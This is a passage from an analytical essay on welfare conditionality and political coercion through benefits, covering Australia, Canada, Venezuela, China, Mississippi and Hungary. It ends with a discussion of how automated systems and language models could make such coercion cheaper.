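The second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examines who lost payments. First Nations people were 46% of those affected but 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded difficulty such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people an average of about A$1,450, or close to four weeks of benefit. To claim for anything further, such as a lost tenancy, people had to find old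 records themselves, which the Ombudsman called unfair. He also objected that in the Penalty Zone the software suspends the payment as soon as a failure is recorded, which makes the penalty harder to challenge. He proposed five days' grace.

The 964 were a small part of the problem. In March 2025 the department paused more types of penalty, and ACOSS, the national body for welfare organisations, said the newly found failures had affected over 10,000 people. In June the consultancy Deloitte, which the department had hired to test the software, concluded that nobody could vouch for the decisions it produced.

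Two of the paused powers returned on 26 October 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. One lets officials cancel a payment when a suspended person does not get back in touch within four weeks. The Antipoverty Centre says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that more than 80,000 payments ended this way in the year before the pause. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's secretary, Duggan, expects the other penalties to return in early 2027, with a person involved in key decisions where the law requires it. The 2022 law also required the department to adopt rules protecting people who use its digital services, and the department was consulting on a draft in September 2026.

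The agency can cancel a payment for some failures even when the recipient has no points. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man who applied for unemployment benefit in June 2025 and waited five weeks for approval. Two days after approving the payment, the agency cancelled it because he had not entered into a job plan within 28 days of an interview.

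### Whether conduct conditions raise employment

The best argument for conduct conditions is that unemployment gets harder to leave the longer it lasts, and people put off unpleasant tasks. Someone who would have found a job in month two may still be unemployed in month ten, when employers are wary of her. A deadline with money attached gets her to act while finding work is still easy. Taxpayers are also more willing to fund a generous benefit if recipients are visibly trying to find work. Nebraska's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, said in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that the new work requirement would help people towards economic stability.

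There is decent evidence for part of this. In the 1990s Kentucky randomly assigned some unemployed people to compulsory job-search help and training. They drew benefits for about two weeks less and earned around $1,000 more over the following year. Many stopped claiming when they got the letter about the requirement, before any training began. A study of welfare recipients in Rotterdam, published in 2004, found that those who had been sanctioned moved into work about twice as fast. Large American experiments in the 1990s raised employment among single mothers, but the effect faded over five years. The women's total income hardly rose, because they lost roughly as much in benefits as they gained in wages.

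Later findings are less favourable. Swiss researchers found that people earned less in jobs they took after a sanction. In 2023, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions reported that Universal Credit sanctions slowed people's return to better-paid work. In Virginia, economists compared food-stamp recipients just under 50, who faced a work requirement, with those just over 50, who did not. The requirement halved participation in the programme and had no detectable effect on employment.

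Much of the disagreement is about who is subject to the rule. The Kentucky claimants had recently lost jobs and could look for new ones. Most Medicaid members already work, look after someone or are ill, so a requirement can raise employment only among the rest, who in Arkansas were under 5% of the target group. Nebraska DHHS's *DHHS and Federal Partners Collaborate to Implement Nation's First Medicaid Work Requirements* cites research linking work requirements with higher and steadier incomes, but this association does not show that the requirements caused them, and the results from Arkansas, where researchers could test the effect, are evidence against it. The Ombudsman objects more broadly that with Australian unemployment near its natural rate, many people will not find a job however hard they try. Pressure on them may change who gets a vacancy without creating more vacancies.

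### Restricting what the money buys

A government can also pay the benefit in full but control how people spend it. From 2016 Australia put 80% of the benefits of most working-age claimants in a few regions, many with large First Nations populations, onto a Cashless Debit Card. Card payments carry a code for the type of shop, so the operator could decline any purchase at a liquor store or betting agency. Claimants could not withdraw cash with the card.

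The first evaluation, by consultants in 2017, found that about four in ten drinkers on the card said they drank less often. The Auditor-General then examined the trial and concluded that the department had monitored it too poorly for anyone to say whether it had reduced harm. A University of Adelaide team found signs of less drinking in 2021 but could not separate the card's effect from that of other local measures, such as limits on alcohol sales. In 2022 the Auditor-General again found that the department had not shown that the card was meeting its aims. A new government abolished the card in March 2023.

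Australia kept compulsory income management in the Northern Territory under a different card. Economists have studied its rollout there in 2007 and 2008, when the government extended it to one Aboriginal community after another. Babies whose mothers were pregnant when it arrived weighed about 85 grams less at birth on average. The researchers suspect that the change disrupted families' access to money, an effect of how the policy was administered more than of the spending restriction itself.

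American food stamps have never covered alcohol or tobacco. Since January 2026, a growing number of states have also barred soft drinks, and some have barred sweets, with federal permission. The shop's till enforces these restrictions by identifying each product from its barcode and blocking barred items from being charged to the benefit card. Supporters argue that a nutrition programme should not pay for drinks that contribute to diabetes, which the public then pays to treat.

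Such a limit has little effect on a family with other money. Suppose a household gets $400 a month in food stamps and spends $600 on groceries, including $30 on soft drinks. It can pay for the drinks out of its own $200 without changing what it buys. A household that has only the $400 for groceries has to stop buying them. How far any restriction on a payment controls a person depends on how much else she has to live on.

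### Digital currencies and expiry dates

A central bank digital currency could in principle have such spending limits built into the money. The central bank, or a bank acting for it, would attach a rule to each payment limiting where, on what or by when the recipient may spend it, and the payment software would refuse any transfer that broke the rule. This is called programmable money.

China and India have already tested digital money that expires or can be spent only on certain things. In October 2020 the Chinese city of Shenzhen gave 50,000 residents 200 yuan each in digital currency that expired within about a week. China has since used the digital yuan in many such giveaways, but nobody depended on them for income. India's central bank has run pilots in which a digital rupee can pay only for a set purpose, such as a tenant farmer's seed and fertiliser. None of these schemes replaced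 an ordinary welfare payment across a country.

Other plans remain proposals, and their sponsors have mostly promised to leave this feature out. The European Commission's 2023 draft law for a digital euro forbids making it programmable in this sense. The Bank of England and the Treasury have said that a possible digital pound would not be programmable in this way either. In January 2025 Trump banned American agencies from creating a central bank digital currency.

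Governments don't need a programmable currency to limit where and when people spend their payments. In 2025 South Korea gave residents consumption coupons, which many received as credit on their ordinary bank cards. The coupons worked only in smaller local businesses and expired at the end of November. Their purpose was to help shopkeepers, and nothing suggests a political one. But South Korea took a few weeks to put these limits on payments to nearly everybody, so governments would keep most of this power even if programmable currency were banned.

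### Canada's account freezes

In early 2022, truck drivers and others opposed to pandemic rules blocked the centre of Ottawa for weeks and, for a time, several border crossings. On 14 February the Canadian cabinet invoked the Emergencies Act, and the next day it ordered banks to stop dealing with anyone taking part in the prohibited assemblies. The police sent banks the names of people they believed to be involved, and banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million without a court order or notice to the customers. The order also protected banks from being sued if they acted in good faith.

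The banks needed no new technology, since they already screen customers against sanctions lists. The freeze also affected people whom nobody suspected, because a spouse who shared an account lost access to it too. The government wanted to make people leave, and it lifted the measures on 23 February, after police had cleared the streets. By then most of the accounts were open again.

A public inquiry under the judge Paul Rouleau concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold for using the Act. He criticised the lack of a procedure for people to get their names off the list. In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled instead that the declaration of an emergency was unreasonable. He also found that the measures breached the right to free expression, since they covered people who had come only to protest, and that the way banks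 and police shared financial information was an unreasonable search. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in January 2026.

The government has always maintained that it acted against an illegal blockade, not opinions. Neither court found that it had set out to punish dissent, and it did not take away anyone's benefits. But pensions and child benefits arrive in the same bank accounts as wages, so a freeze cuts off access to them too. The courts took almost two years to rule, and the freezes lasted about a week. A family with savings elsewhere or another way to receive money could get through that week much more easily than one that relied on a single account.

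## Benefits tied to political loyalty in Venezuela, China and earlier cases

Canada's account freezes lasted about a week, but Venezuela's government has for years sold cheap food through neighbourhood committees dominated by its supporters and paid cash bonuses through an online platform registered to the ruling party. Researchers have documented these arrangements well, but have found it much harder to establish how many people lost benefits for political reasons or how many votes the system changed.

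### The Homeland Card and Patria

Nicolás Maduro's government introduced the Homeland Card (Carnet de la Patria), an identity card with a QR code, in 2017. The card connects its holder to Patria, an online system through which the state pays cash bonuses, registers families for cheap food and sells subsidised petrol. The government said that the card was voluntary and helped subsidies reach the neediest. By May 2018 Maduro was claiming more than 16 million cardholders in a country of about 32 million, according to the Miami Herald's *Venezuela's Maduro aims to turn empty stomachs into full ballot boxes*.

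*Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, reports that Patria users must regularly update their details and answer surveys about their income and purchases to stay eligible. Patria also records their relatives, the health workers who treated them, the people they lend their cars to, and the personal details of anyone who sends them money or receives it from them. Nobody checks whether these people agreed, so the database includes Venezuelans who have never signed up. The transport and social security institutes also exchange records with Patria.

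This makes Patria a linked register, like the ones in Haryana and Serbia, but the government publishes no clear criteria for who gets a bonus. Bismillah Bee in Telangana eventually found out which car had caused her to lose her food card, but a Venezuelan who receives no bonus cannot check the decision against published rules.

Patria's web address belongs to the ruling United Socialist Party (PSUV) rather than to a state agency, though a foundation under the vice-president's office manages the system, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency. The registration doesn't prove that party staff can read the database. But one of the Patria apps has signed people up for party rallies as well as for food, which suggests little effort to keep party activity and welfare separate.

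### Food boxes

In 2016, when falling oil revenue had made general price subsidies unaffordable, Venezuela's government began selling families boxes of basic food at a fraction of the market price. Venezuelans call them CLAP boxes, after the Spanish initials of the Local Committees for Supply and Production that hand them out.

*How Clientelism Works* (Rodríguez, 2024), a study of one state election, describes how the committees are run. Each has nine members. Pro-government movements appoint four and the Bolivarian militia appoints a fifth. Residents elect two, the neighbourhood council names one, and these eight choose the last. A distributor on each block, usually responsible for no more than 15 families, delivers the boxes and collects the money. Distributors belong to the organisations that recruit people for government rallies, so they know which neighbours attended, though they are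 unlikely to know how anyone voted.

*Encuesta Nacional sobre Condiciones de Vida 2025* (2026), a survey of 11,352 households by the Andrés Bello Catholic University in Caracas, found that 81.7% received Venezuela's government food boxes. A third of those households got a box every month, and just over half waited two or three months between boxes. The boxes went to 87% of households in extreme poverty, but also to 63% of those that were not poor. A programme this broad must feed millions of opposition voters.

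Sources disagree about whether a family needs the card to get a box. The EUAA says it does, while Rodríguez says that families were encouraged to register through Patria but did not have to. Practice may well differ between committees.

Some committees have openly favoured government supporters. In 2017, one member told the anti-corruption group Transparencia Venezuela that there was never enough food for everyone, so it went first to people who stood by the president. The member added that opponents should not ask for it. A member in Miranda state said of shortages, "if we have to prioritize, we prioritize". Freddy Bernal, who ran the programme nationally, called the accusation of political bias a complete lie.

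The Miami Herald interviewed claimants whose accounts supported each version. Two sisters in their fifties, both former paramedics who opposed the government, said they had each lost 77 pounds since 2015. They blamed their politics for their exclusion from food programmes, though they had also refused to apply for the card. Jennifer Lizarazo, a Maduro supporter in Caracas, said friends who didn't vote for the government still received boxes. These anecdotes show that some committees discriminated, but not how often.

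The threat of losing a benefit is more frightening to a household that has little else to live on. Rodríguez calculates that the boxes made up about 7% of the average household's food consumption in 2020, an amount a family with wages could replace. Poor families also rely on the bonuses. UCAB puts income in the poorest tenth of the population at about $18 a person a month, or $72 for a family of four. Households in extreme poverty that received bonuses got about $26 on average. If the family of four received that every month, the bonus would be more than a third of its income.

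Households that were not poor received about $53 in bonuses, twice as much as those in extreme poverty, because the government now pays public employees partly in bonuses. Teachers and clerks therefore collect part of their wages through Patria too.

### Scanning cards near polling stations

On election days the PSUV sets up booths called red points near polling stations. Party workers there record voters in a party database by scanning their Homeland Cards or typing in their identity numbers. Azpúrua and Puyosa report that the party then calls benefit recipients who have not yet appeared and tells them to vote. The practice is well documented, and party leaders have defended the booths as a way to encourage turnout.

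During the 2018 presidential campaign, Maduro himself told a rally that he was thinking of giving a prize to people who voted with the card, and summed up the idea as "You give, I give". He later backed away from the prize, which would have broken Venezuela's law against vote-buying. At another rally he told people to vote for whomever they liked, as long as they voted.

A scan at a red point records that a person came to vote but cannot record whom they chose, because the voting machines have no known connection to the card system. Luis Lander, who directed the Venezuelan Electoral Observatory, a monitoring group, told the Miami Herald that the system could not violate the secrecy of the vote, but that people were not convinced. In 2018 a rumour spread that the QR code could reveal a person's choice, and according to Azpúrua and Puyosa some of those who believed it felt more pressure to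 vote for the ruling party.

The party could therefore punish people for staying at home, but could not identify those who had voted against it. Party organisers noticed that an employee of a state-run oil company in Maracaibo, whom the Herald called Daniel, had not scanned his card, and fetched him from his house. He let the voting machine time out, which voided his ballot, then went to the red point and said that he had voted.

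Evidence that officials carried out the threat is weaker than evidence that they made it. Azpúrua and Puyosa write that people who voted "may" receive a bonus afterwards and that those who abstained "may" lose benefits, but they do not say how often either happened. Officials may not need to cut anyone off to raise turnout, as long as people believe they could lose their benefits.

### How many votes it changed

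In *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* (2018), Michael Penfold, a political scientist in Caracas, makes the best-known case that the system changed election results. He studied the regional elections of October 2017, the first in which the card and the red points were used together. Polls had favoured the opposition, but government candidates won 18 of 23 states with 54% of the vote in a year of hyperinflation and hunger.

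Voters said they had to renew their cards at the red points, and some said party workers kept their cards until they had voted. Penfold compared the results with the 2015 legislative election, adjusting for lower turnout and emigration. He estimated that 656,000 votes had moved from the opposition to the government, and suggested that large-scale clientelism and intimidation might help explain the shift.

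He acknowledged that some of this evidence was weak. He said nobody could confirm the reports of compulsory renewal across the country, and he listed other possible causes, including anger at American sanctions and at street protests, and votes cast in other people's names. National turnout was about 61%, higher than in the local elections four years earlier but lower than a decade before, when nobody had a card. Part of his case also rests on a telephone poll of 1,200 people by experts working for the opposition. The card arrived at the same time as several other changes, so comparing two elections cannot isolate its effect.

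Surveys taken at a single moment have a different problem, because they can't show whether officials favored government supporters or supporters were more willing to accept the boxes. CSIS's *The Maduro Diet*, a 2018 commentary from an American think tank, reports that 83% of pro-Maduro voters called the boxes their main source of food, against 14% of independents, and interprets this as a sign that the government was feeding its own side. But suppose the government offers a box to everyone who promises to support it. Its supporters lose nothing by agreeing, so they all accept, while many opponents refuse. Most recipients will then be government supporters, even though everyone got the same offer.

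Rodríguez looked for an event that changed how much the government needed votes but not who the voters were. In November 2021, an opposition candidate was leading in the race for governor of Barinas, the home state of the late president Hugo Chávez. On 30 November, in a ruling almost nobody had expected, the Supreme Court found that the candidate should not have been on the ballot and ordered a new election for 9 January 2022. Until that vote, the government had a strong reason to win over voters in Barinas but no such reason in neighbouring Apure, a similar state where its candidate had narrowly won.

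In March 2022 interviewers asked 2,500 heads of household in the two states when they had received boxes and how they had voted. Rodríguez then compared the change in Barinas with the change in Apure. He found that the odds of a Barinas household receiving at least one box were about 3.9 times as high as they would otherwise have been. He also estimated that the number of boxes increased by around 30%, but this result is only borderline significant. People in Barinas were also much more likely to say their December box had come early.

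Most of the extra food went to people other than the government's loyal supporters. People who had voted for third-party candidates in November received about 26% more boxes than people who had voted for the PSUV, while voters for the main opposition coalition received about as many as PSUV voters. Rodríguez also reports larger increases among people who identified with the opposition but disliked the main coalition. However, they differed from Maduro's supporters by only about 6%, too small to distinguish reliably from chance in the survey.

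The result makes sense for a party that wants to win. Committed supporters will vote for it anyway, and a box probably won't change a committed opponent's vote, so scarce food is best spent on the undecided. But the opposition won the repeat election by 14 points, after many third-party voters moved to its candidate. Recipients of extra boxes seemed somewhat more likely to switch to the government, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Rodríguez allowed for differences between municipalities.

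The Barinas study has limits too. Respondents had to remember deliveries from months earlier and tell a stranger how they had voted. The share of all households receiving boxes rose in both states before the repeat election, but rose less in Barinas in absolute terms. The effect on all voters therefore depends on the statistical model, although the effect on third-party voters is visible in the raw figures. A government can also spend more freely on one state than in a national election.

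Penfold describes a threat that gets people to vote, while Rodríguez measures a reward for people who might change sides. A party can use both. Rodríguez's finding shows that food did not simply go to the most loyal, since for a few weeks wavering voters in Barinas were better placed to receive it than faithful ones.

The best evidence that Venezuelan officials punished opponents predates the card by more than a decade. In 2004 Chávez's government circulated a database of people who had signed a petition for a referendum on removing him. Rodríguez and three other economists matched the list to household surveys and found that, after it came out, signers' earnings fell by about 5% and fewer of them had jobs. The study covers employment rather than welfare, but it identifies the people on the list and measures their losses, which no study of the card has done.

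### After Maduro

The system did not keep enough voters loyal in July 2024. Tally sheets that the opposition collected from most polling stations gave its presidential candidate about two-thirds of the vote, but the electoral council declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. The government then turned to arrests. It also updated VenApp, an app for complaints about public services, so that users could report protesters.

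Threats to deny benefits could also be followed by prison. Azpúrua and Puyosa describe Marggie Orozco, a 65-year-old doctor who sent a WhatsApp recording criticising the government and urging people to vote. Members of her community council, who had earlier threatened to exclude her from benefits, reported her. A court sentenced her to 30 years in prison.

Payments through Patria continued after American forces removed Maduro on 3 January 2026 and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president. *Pagan Bono de Corresponsabilidad y Formación de noviembre a trabajadores* (Cardozo, 2026) reports that on 9 November her interim government began paying one group of public workers a bonus of at least 106,300 bolívares, about $118. A week later, the government released a payment of 135,000 bolívares to public workers through Patria (Pacheco, 2026, *Activan pago del Ingreso Integral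 y Bono Especial de Fin de Año*). Another instalment followed on 30 November (CiudadCCS, *Sistema Patria inicia entrega de segunda parte del Ingreso Integral*).

The platform also has uses unrelated to political control. Two earthquakes struck on 24 June, and within three days the government had put a form on Patria asking users whether anyone in the family was hurt and how badly their home was damaged. *Sistema Patria habilita registro especial y Bono de Contingencia 2026* (Lugo, 2026), a state radio report, describes the form and an emergency bonus. Few governments could contact so many households so quickly, and a successor who wanted to help people would have good reason to keep the system.

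None of these announcements mentions a political condition. But the register still holds the data that Maduro's government gathered, and Azpúrua and Puyosa argue that the whole surveillance system will survive changes of leader unless someone dismantles it. They made a similar argument to the US Congress in July in *Venezuela's Digital Repression and Surveillance System* (Puyosa and Azpúrua, 2026).

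### Dibao and repressive assistance

In China, by one account, officials have steered welfare towards people they distrust. Dibao, the minimum living standard guarantee, tops up household incomes that fall below a line set by local government. It spread through cities in the 1990s, as state companies laid off large numbers of workers, and later to the countryside. Formally, eligibility does not depend on recipients' conduct. In practice the rules are hard to follow, and a 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences found that only 20–30% of entitled households received dibao, according to Leng's *How China's 'dibao' social safety net is being used to silence dissent*.

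Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks politics explains part of the confusion. Chinese officials monitor what they call targeted populations, people they consider likely to cause trouble. These include former prisoners, persistent petitioners and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement the government banned in 1999. Pan argues that during the 2000s the drive for stability spread into the welfare system, and local officials began giving Dibao to such people to manage them. She calls the spread of one policy's aims into unrelated parts of government "seepage", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), a summary of her book.

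She calls this use of benefits repressive assistance. Delivering the money gives the neighbourhood official a reason to visit the recipient's home regularly, ask about the family's work and visitors, and notice if the recipient is away. He can do this without ever threatening to stop the money. The recipient becomes indebted to the official and dependent on the next payment. The visits are also part of a re-education programme.

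Pan tests the idea in the chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance*, using a nationally representative survey and news announcements about Dibao. She finds that repressive assistance may not reduce protest and similar activity among targeted populations on average, but that it did deter specific activities among individuals whom officials closely managed and monitored. She also finds that people who are refused Dibao while others receive it think less of the authorities and sometimes protest.

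This evidence has other possible explanations. Former prisoners struggle to find work, so an office that cared only about income would enrol many of them too. Dibao and close supervision often come together, so an effect credited to the money might come from the supervision alone. People under close watch also have the most reason to tell an interviewer that they have never protested. The low coverage that Leng cites could result from small local budgets and poor information about incomes as easily as from politics.

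Scholars also disagree about when Dibao became a means of keeping order. Political scientist Dorothy Solinger thinks it was meant from the beginning to keep laid-off workers quiet. If she is right, the stability drive of the 2000s strengthened a purpose the program already had. Solinger and Pan agree that officials wanted calm, but pacifying a whole class of unemployed workers does not require choosing recipients one by one, as Pan says officials did.

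### Mississippi, housing oaths and Hungary

In the autumn of 1962, while civil rights workers were helping Black residents of Leflore County, Mississippi, register to vote, the county's governing board stopped handing out surplus federal food. More than 20,000 people there, most of them Black, relied on this food through the winter, when there was no farm work. Officials blamed the expense, but few people believed them because of the timing. Neighbouring Sunflower County also restricted its food aid.

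The Leflore cut affected everyone, including families who had never tried to register to vote. An official who cannot tell opponents from others, or does not care to, can still punish a whole community and let people blame the activists. A 1962 Mississippi law also made individual reprisals possible by requiring newspapers to print the names of people who applied to register, which employers and landlords could read. Fannie Lou Hamer, later one of the movement's leaders, lost her home and job on a Sunflower County plantation after trying to register in August 1962.

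The food cut backfired. Supporters in the North sent truckloads of food, and the comedian Dick Gregory flew in a planeload. Families collected it from the same organisers who were urging them to register to vote, and in early 1963 hundreds tried to register at the courthouse. The county resumed distribution that spring under federal pressure.

In 1952 the US Congress adopted an amendment by Ralph Gwinn, a New York Republican, that barred members of organisations on the attorney general's list of subversive groups from federally funded public housing. Local housing authorities told tenants to either sign a certificate that nobody in the household belonged to a listed group or leave.

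Tenants who refused went to court, and judges in several states and in Washington, DC, ruled for them. The Supreme Court of Illinois reasoned that the law had created the housing authority to clear slums and house people on low incomes, and that excluding qualified tenants because of the organizations they belonged to did not serve that purpose. The federal government had stopped enforcing the rule by 1956. The condition was written on the form, so the motive in this case does not have to be inferred.

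In Hungary, officials used unwritten threats. Mayors have had a large say in who gets a place on public works schemes, which pay more than basic social assistance. The political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young surveyed rural voters after the 2014 parliamentary election. According to Rodríguez's summary, they argue that threats to withdraw existing benefits were common and targeted the party's core voters.

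People are reluctant to admit that a mayor threatened them, so Mares and Young used a list experiment. Suppose half the respondents see a list of four ordinary campaign events, such as receiving a leaflet, and say how many they experienced but not which ones. The other half see the same list with a threat about benefits added. If the first group reports 2.00 events on average and the second 2.07, about 7% of people experienced the threat, and no individual has told the interviewer anything dangerous. The method gives a share for the whole sample, with a wide margin of error, and it cannot identify who made a threat or whether anyone carried it out.

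The Hungarian mayors and the officials in Barinas seem to have picked opposite targets because they were using different tactics. A party rewards people it hopes to win over, but it can threaten only those who have something to lose. In a village where the mayor has been handing out jobs for years, these are often the party's own voters.

### What made the coercion possible

Political conditions on benefits have worked best on people with few alternatives. Venezuela's food boxes mattered more during the hyperinflation of 2018 than they would have in a country where wages covered the cost of food, and Leflore County cut its aid at the start of the season when farm workers earned least. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2017) supports this with a randomised trial in which reducing households' economic vulnerability also reduced clientelism.

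Because a secret ballot hides the vote, officials also relied on actions they could observe, such as a scan at a red point, a signature on a certificate or a name in a newspaper. Citizens could comply where they were observed and otherwise do as they liked, as Daniel did. In Pan's account of China, officials wanted access to recipients more than a gesture of loyalty, and recipients gave them that access by accepting the money.

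Local discretion let officials tie benefits to political loyalty without leaving evidence of a policy. Bernal could deny discrimination in Caracas while a committee in Miranda practised it, and a Hungarian mayor can say that another applicant suited the job better. The housing oath, by contrast, was a written rule, so tenants could challenge it in courts independent of the housing authority.

A Venezuelan family left out of the food box distribution has no comparable place to go, since it would have to complain to the same committee that left it out, and the Supreme Court cancelled the Barinas election result. In Leflore County, help came from private donors outside the county and from the federal government. Political conditions on aid did not last long where people could turn to someone independent of the official making the threat.

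None of this required AI. Mississippi's officials used newspapers, the housing authorities used paper forms, and a Hungarian mayor needed only to know the people in his village. Venezuela uses AI in surveillance cameras that recognise faces and number plates, but Azpúrua and Puyosa describe Patria as a system of forms, QR codes and linked databases.

The Venezuelan system relied on many people. The food boxes went to 7.63 million households in 2025, so if each block distributor serves at most 15 families, the programme needs at least 500,000 distributors. They are neighbours of the people they serve, and any of them can quietly give a box to a household that is not supposed to get one.

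## What automation changes for a government seeking obedience

A party that relies on half a million neighbours to hand out food also relies on them to withhold it, and some will refuse to. Software could take over much of their checking and recording. The effect on claimants' obedience would depend partly on the software and partly on how badly they need the money.

### A simple model of the threat

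Suppose an official wants a claimant to stay away from a protest. In this simple model she obeys when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the government notices if she goes to the protest, q is the chance that it then stops her payment, L is how short of money that would leave her, given her other income, and c is what she loses by staying away, expressed in money. For someone mildly curious about the protest, c is close to zero, but it may be higher than any welfare payment for someone whose son is in prison.

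The table uses invented figures. The claimant needs $800 a month to live on, and in the first four rows her benefit provides all of it.

| | p | q | L | Threat (p × q × L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks and paper files | 0.05 | 0.5 | $800 | $20 |
| Surer enforcement only | 0.05 | 0.95 | $800 | $38 |
| Better detection only | 0.9 | 0.5 | $800 | $360 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.95 | $800 | $684 |
| Both, with $600 of other income | 0.9 | 0.95 | $200 | $171 |

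Better detection matters more than surer enforcement here because the chance of detection, p, started so low. If the claimant had $600 from another source, losing her benefit would leave her only $200 short, and the threat would fall by three-quarters with the same software.

Claimants respond to the p and q they believe in, which is why a rumour about the Homeland Card could put pressure on Venezuelan voters even though the card could not reveal their votes. The model leaves out the anger that a cut can cause. In Leflore County, the cut in food aid drove people towards the organisers.

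The calculation also assumes that obedient people are not punished. Suppose the software mistakes one in ten of those who stayed at home for protesters. An obedient claimant can then expect to lose 0.1 × 0.95 × $800 = $76, so obeying saves her $608 instead of $684. If the software mistakes half of them, obeying saves her only $304. A government that punishes people almost at random frightens them but gives them little reason to obey, so accurate software is useful to it.

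### Reading what people say

Governments have mostly had to judge loyalty from acts they could see, such as a scan at a polling-day booth. Language models let them judge it cheaply from what people write. If a million claimants each posted ten short messages a day, and one employee could read 1,000 messages a day, a government would need 10,000 employees to read them all. In 2025, companies charged around ten US cents per million tokens, or word fragments, for small language models. At 40 tokens a message, processing all ten million messages with such a model would cost about $40 a day.

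A model that screens messages for attacks on the government would flag mostly harmless ones. If one in a thousand of 10 million messages attacks the government and the model wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 100,000 harmless messages and at most 10,000 hostile ones. Fraud scores also produce many false flags, but the problem is easier to overcome with messages. Checking a fraud score means investigating the claimant's life, whereas a flagged message is itself the evidence, so a better model can reread all of them for a few dollars more. Claimants can protect themselves by keeping quiet, which may be all the government wants.

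The United States has already linked AI review of people's speech to whether they can keep their visas. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The government said it was acting against supporters of terrorism. That September, a federal judge ruled that its wider effort to deport pro-Palestinian students and academics for their speech violated the First Amendment.

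American and British welfare agencies have described nothing like this in their own systems, including the Medicaid and Universal Credit tools they were planning or testing in 2026. The American systems Dedyaev studied that year use claims, payrolls and case files to look for unemployment fraud, assign Medicaid members to health plans or estimate the risk that a child is being harmed. But a model that can read a payslip can also read a petition, so an agency that wanted to judge people's opinions would need new instructions and a new source of text more than new technology.

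### Officials who look away

Stopping a payment has often required several people to cooperate. If an order has to pass through three officials, and each has a one-in-five chance of stalling it, about half of the orders get through (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), whereas a program carries out all of them.

Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that frontline officials in effect make social policy, because they decide how much attention and leniency each person gets. In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, who studied Dutch agencies, argued that computers move this power to the people who design the system. Dedyaev adds that this shift makes leniency harder. A caseworker can soften a rule for one family, but a rule in code stays the same until somebody rewrites it for everyone.

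Officials do not always use their discretion kindly. Committee members in Venezuela used theirs to favour the president's supporters, and a fixed rule applied by a computer would have stopped them.

Software lets very few people carry out a reprisal, as events in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou showed in June 2022. Customers of several rural banks that had frozen their savings were travelling there to protest. Many found that their pandemic health codes had turned red, which barred them from trains and public places. The guards who turned them away did not have to know why the codes were red. After public anger across the country exposed the scheme, the city's disciplinary authorities said that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authority, and they punished five people.

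Requiring a person to approve each decision may not restore what caseworkers used to provide. Dedyaev cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that the overseers often had no meaningful control and could lend legitimacy to the software's output. Dedyaev thinks the timing of the person's involvement matters. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff see a risk score before they decide whether to investigate a report of child neglect, and the county publishes how often they overrule it.

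China still relies on many people for surveillance. SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* lists grid officers, community workers, opinion monitors and officers who watch former prisoners and people who have protested. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *The Social Foundation of Digital Control*, studied how local authorities in four urban and rural communities carried out surveillance during the pandemic, when health and travel codes were heavily used. They argue that research on the state's overall capacity overlooks how much local practice varies. The red codes in Zhengzhou required few extra staff because the checkpoints and guards were already in place.

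Speed also matters. The $800 in the table is one month's loss. If software stops a payment overnight and an appeal takes six months, even a claimant who wins has to cover $4,800 some other way while waiting.

### Surveillance and repression in China

The best evidence on the effects of greater government surveillance comes from Chinese policing. It concerns databases and cameras rather than benefits, but one study also measured welfare spending.

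Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, assumes that people hide their opinions from a dictator who might punish them, so the dictator cannot tell radical opponents from the mildly discontented. The dictator therefore spends on general welfare to keep the mildly discontented from joining the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everybody content, so Xu predicts that better surveillance will bring more arrests and less welfare.

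Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted her local police, who sent officers to stop her. The second phase put street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts. The systems arrived in different places at different times, so among about 3,000 counties, he could compare changes in those that had them with changes in those that did not.

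Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by an extra 4% to 12% in counties with the first system. Counties with the camera pilots had about 0.1 more political prisoners each per year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Welfare spending still rose in counties with the first system, but by an estimated 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere, while security spending rose by 29 million more.

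Some of these measures are rough. Xu inferred which places had finished the first phase from prizes that the ministry gave to about 40 police bureaus, and bureaus that won prizes may also have been better at securing funding. He partly addresses this by showing that the two groups of counties followed similar trends beforehand. Security spending also pays for ordinary policing, and the list of prisoners includes only cases that human rights groups heard about. By 2017 the difference in prisoners had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but he cannot tell which from his data.

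If Xu is right, a dictatorship with better information may not want more people on benefits. In Xu's model, p rises while L falls, because a government that pays out less has less to take away. Pan's account of Dibao describes the opposite choice, in which officials gave money to the people they distrusted. Both could happen at once if general welfare grew more slowly while more of it went to people under watch. Xu acknowledges that he cannot rule out such targeting.

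Xu measured what governments did with surveillance, while Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether it reduced unrest. They combined police contracts for facial-recognition software with a database of protests and other unrest across China. Where unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

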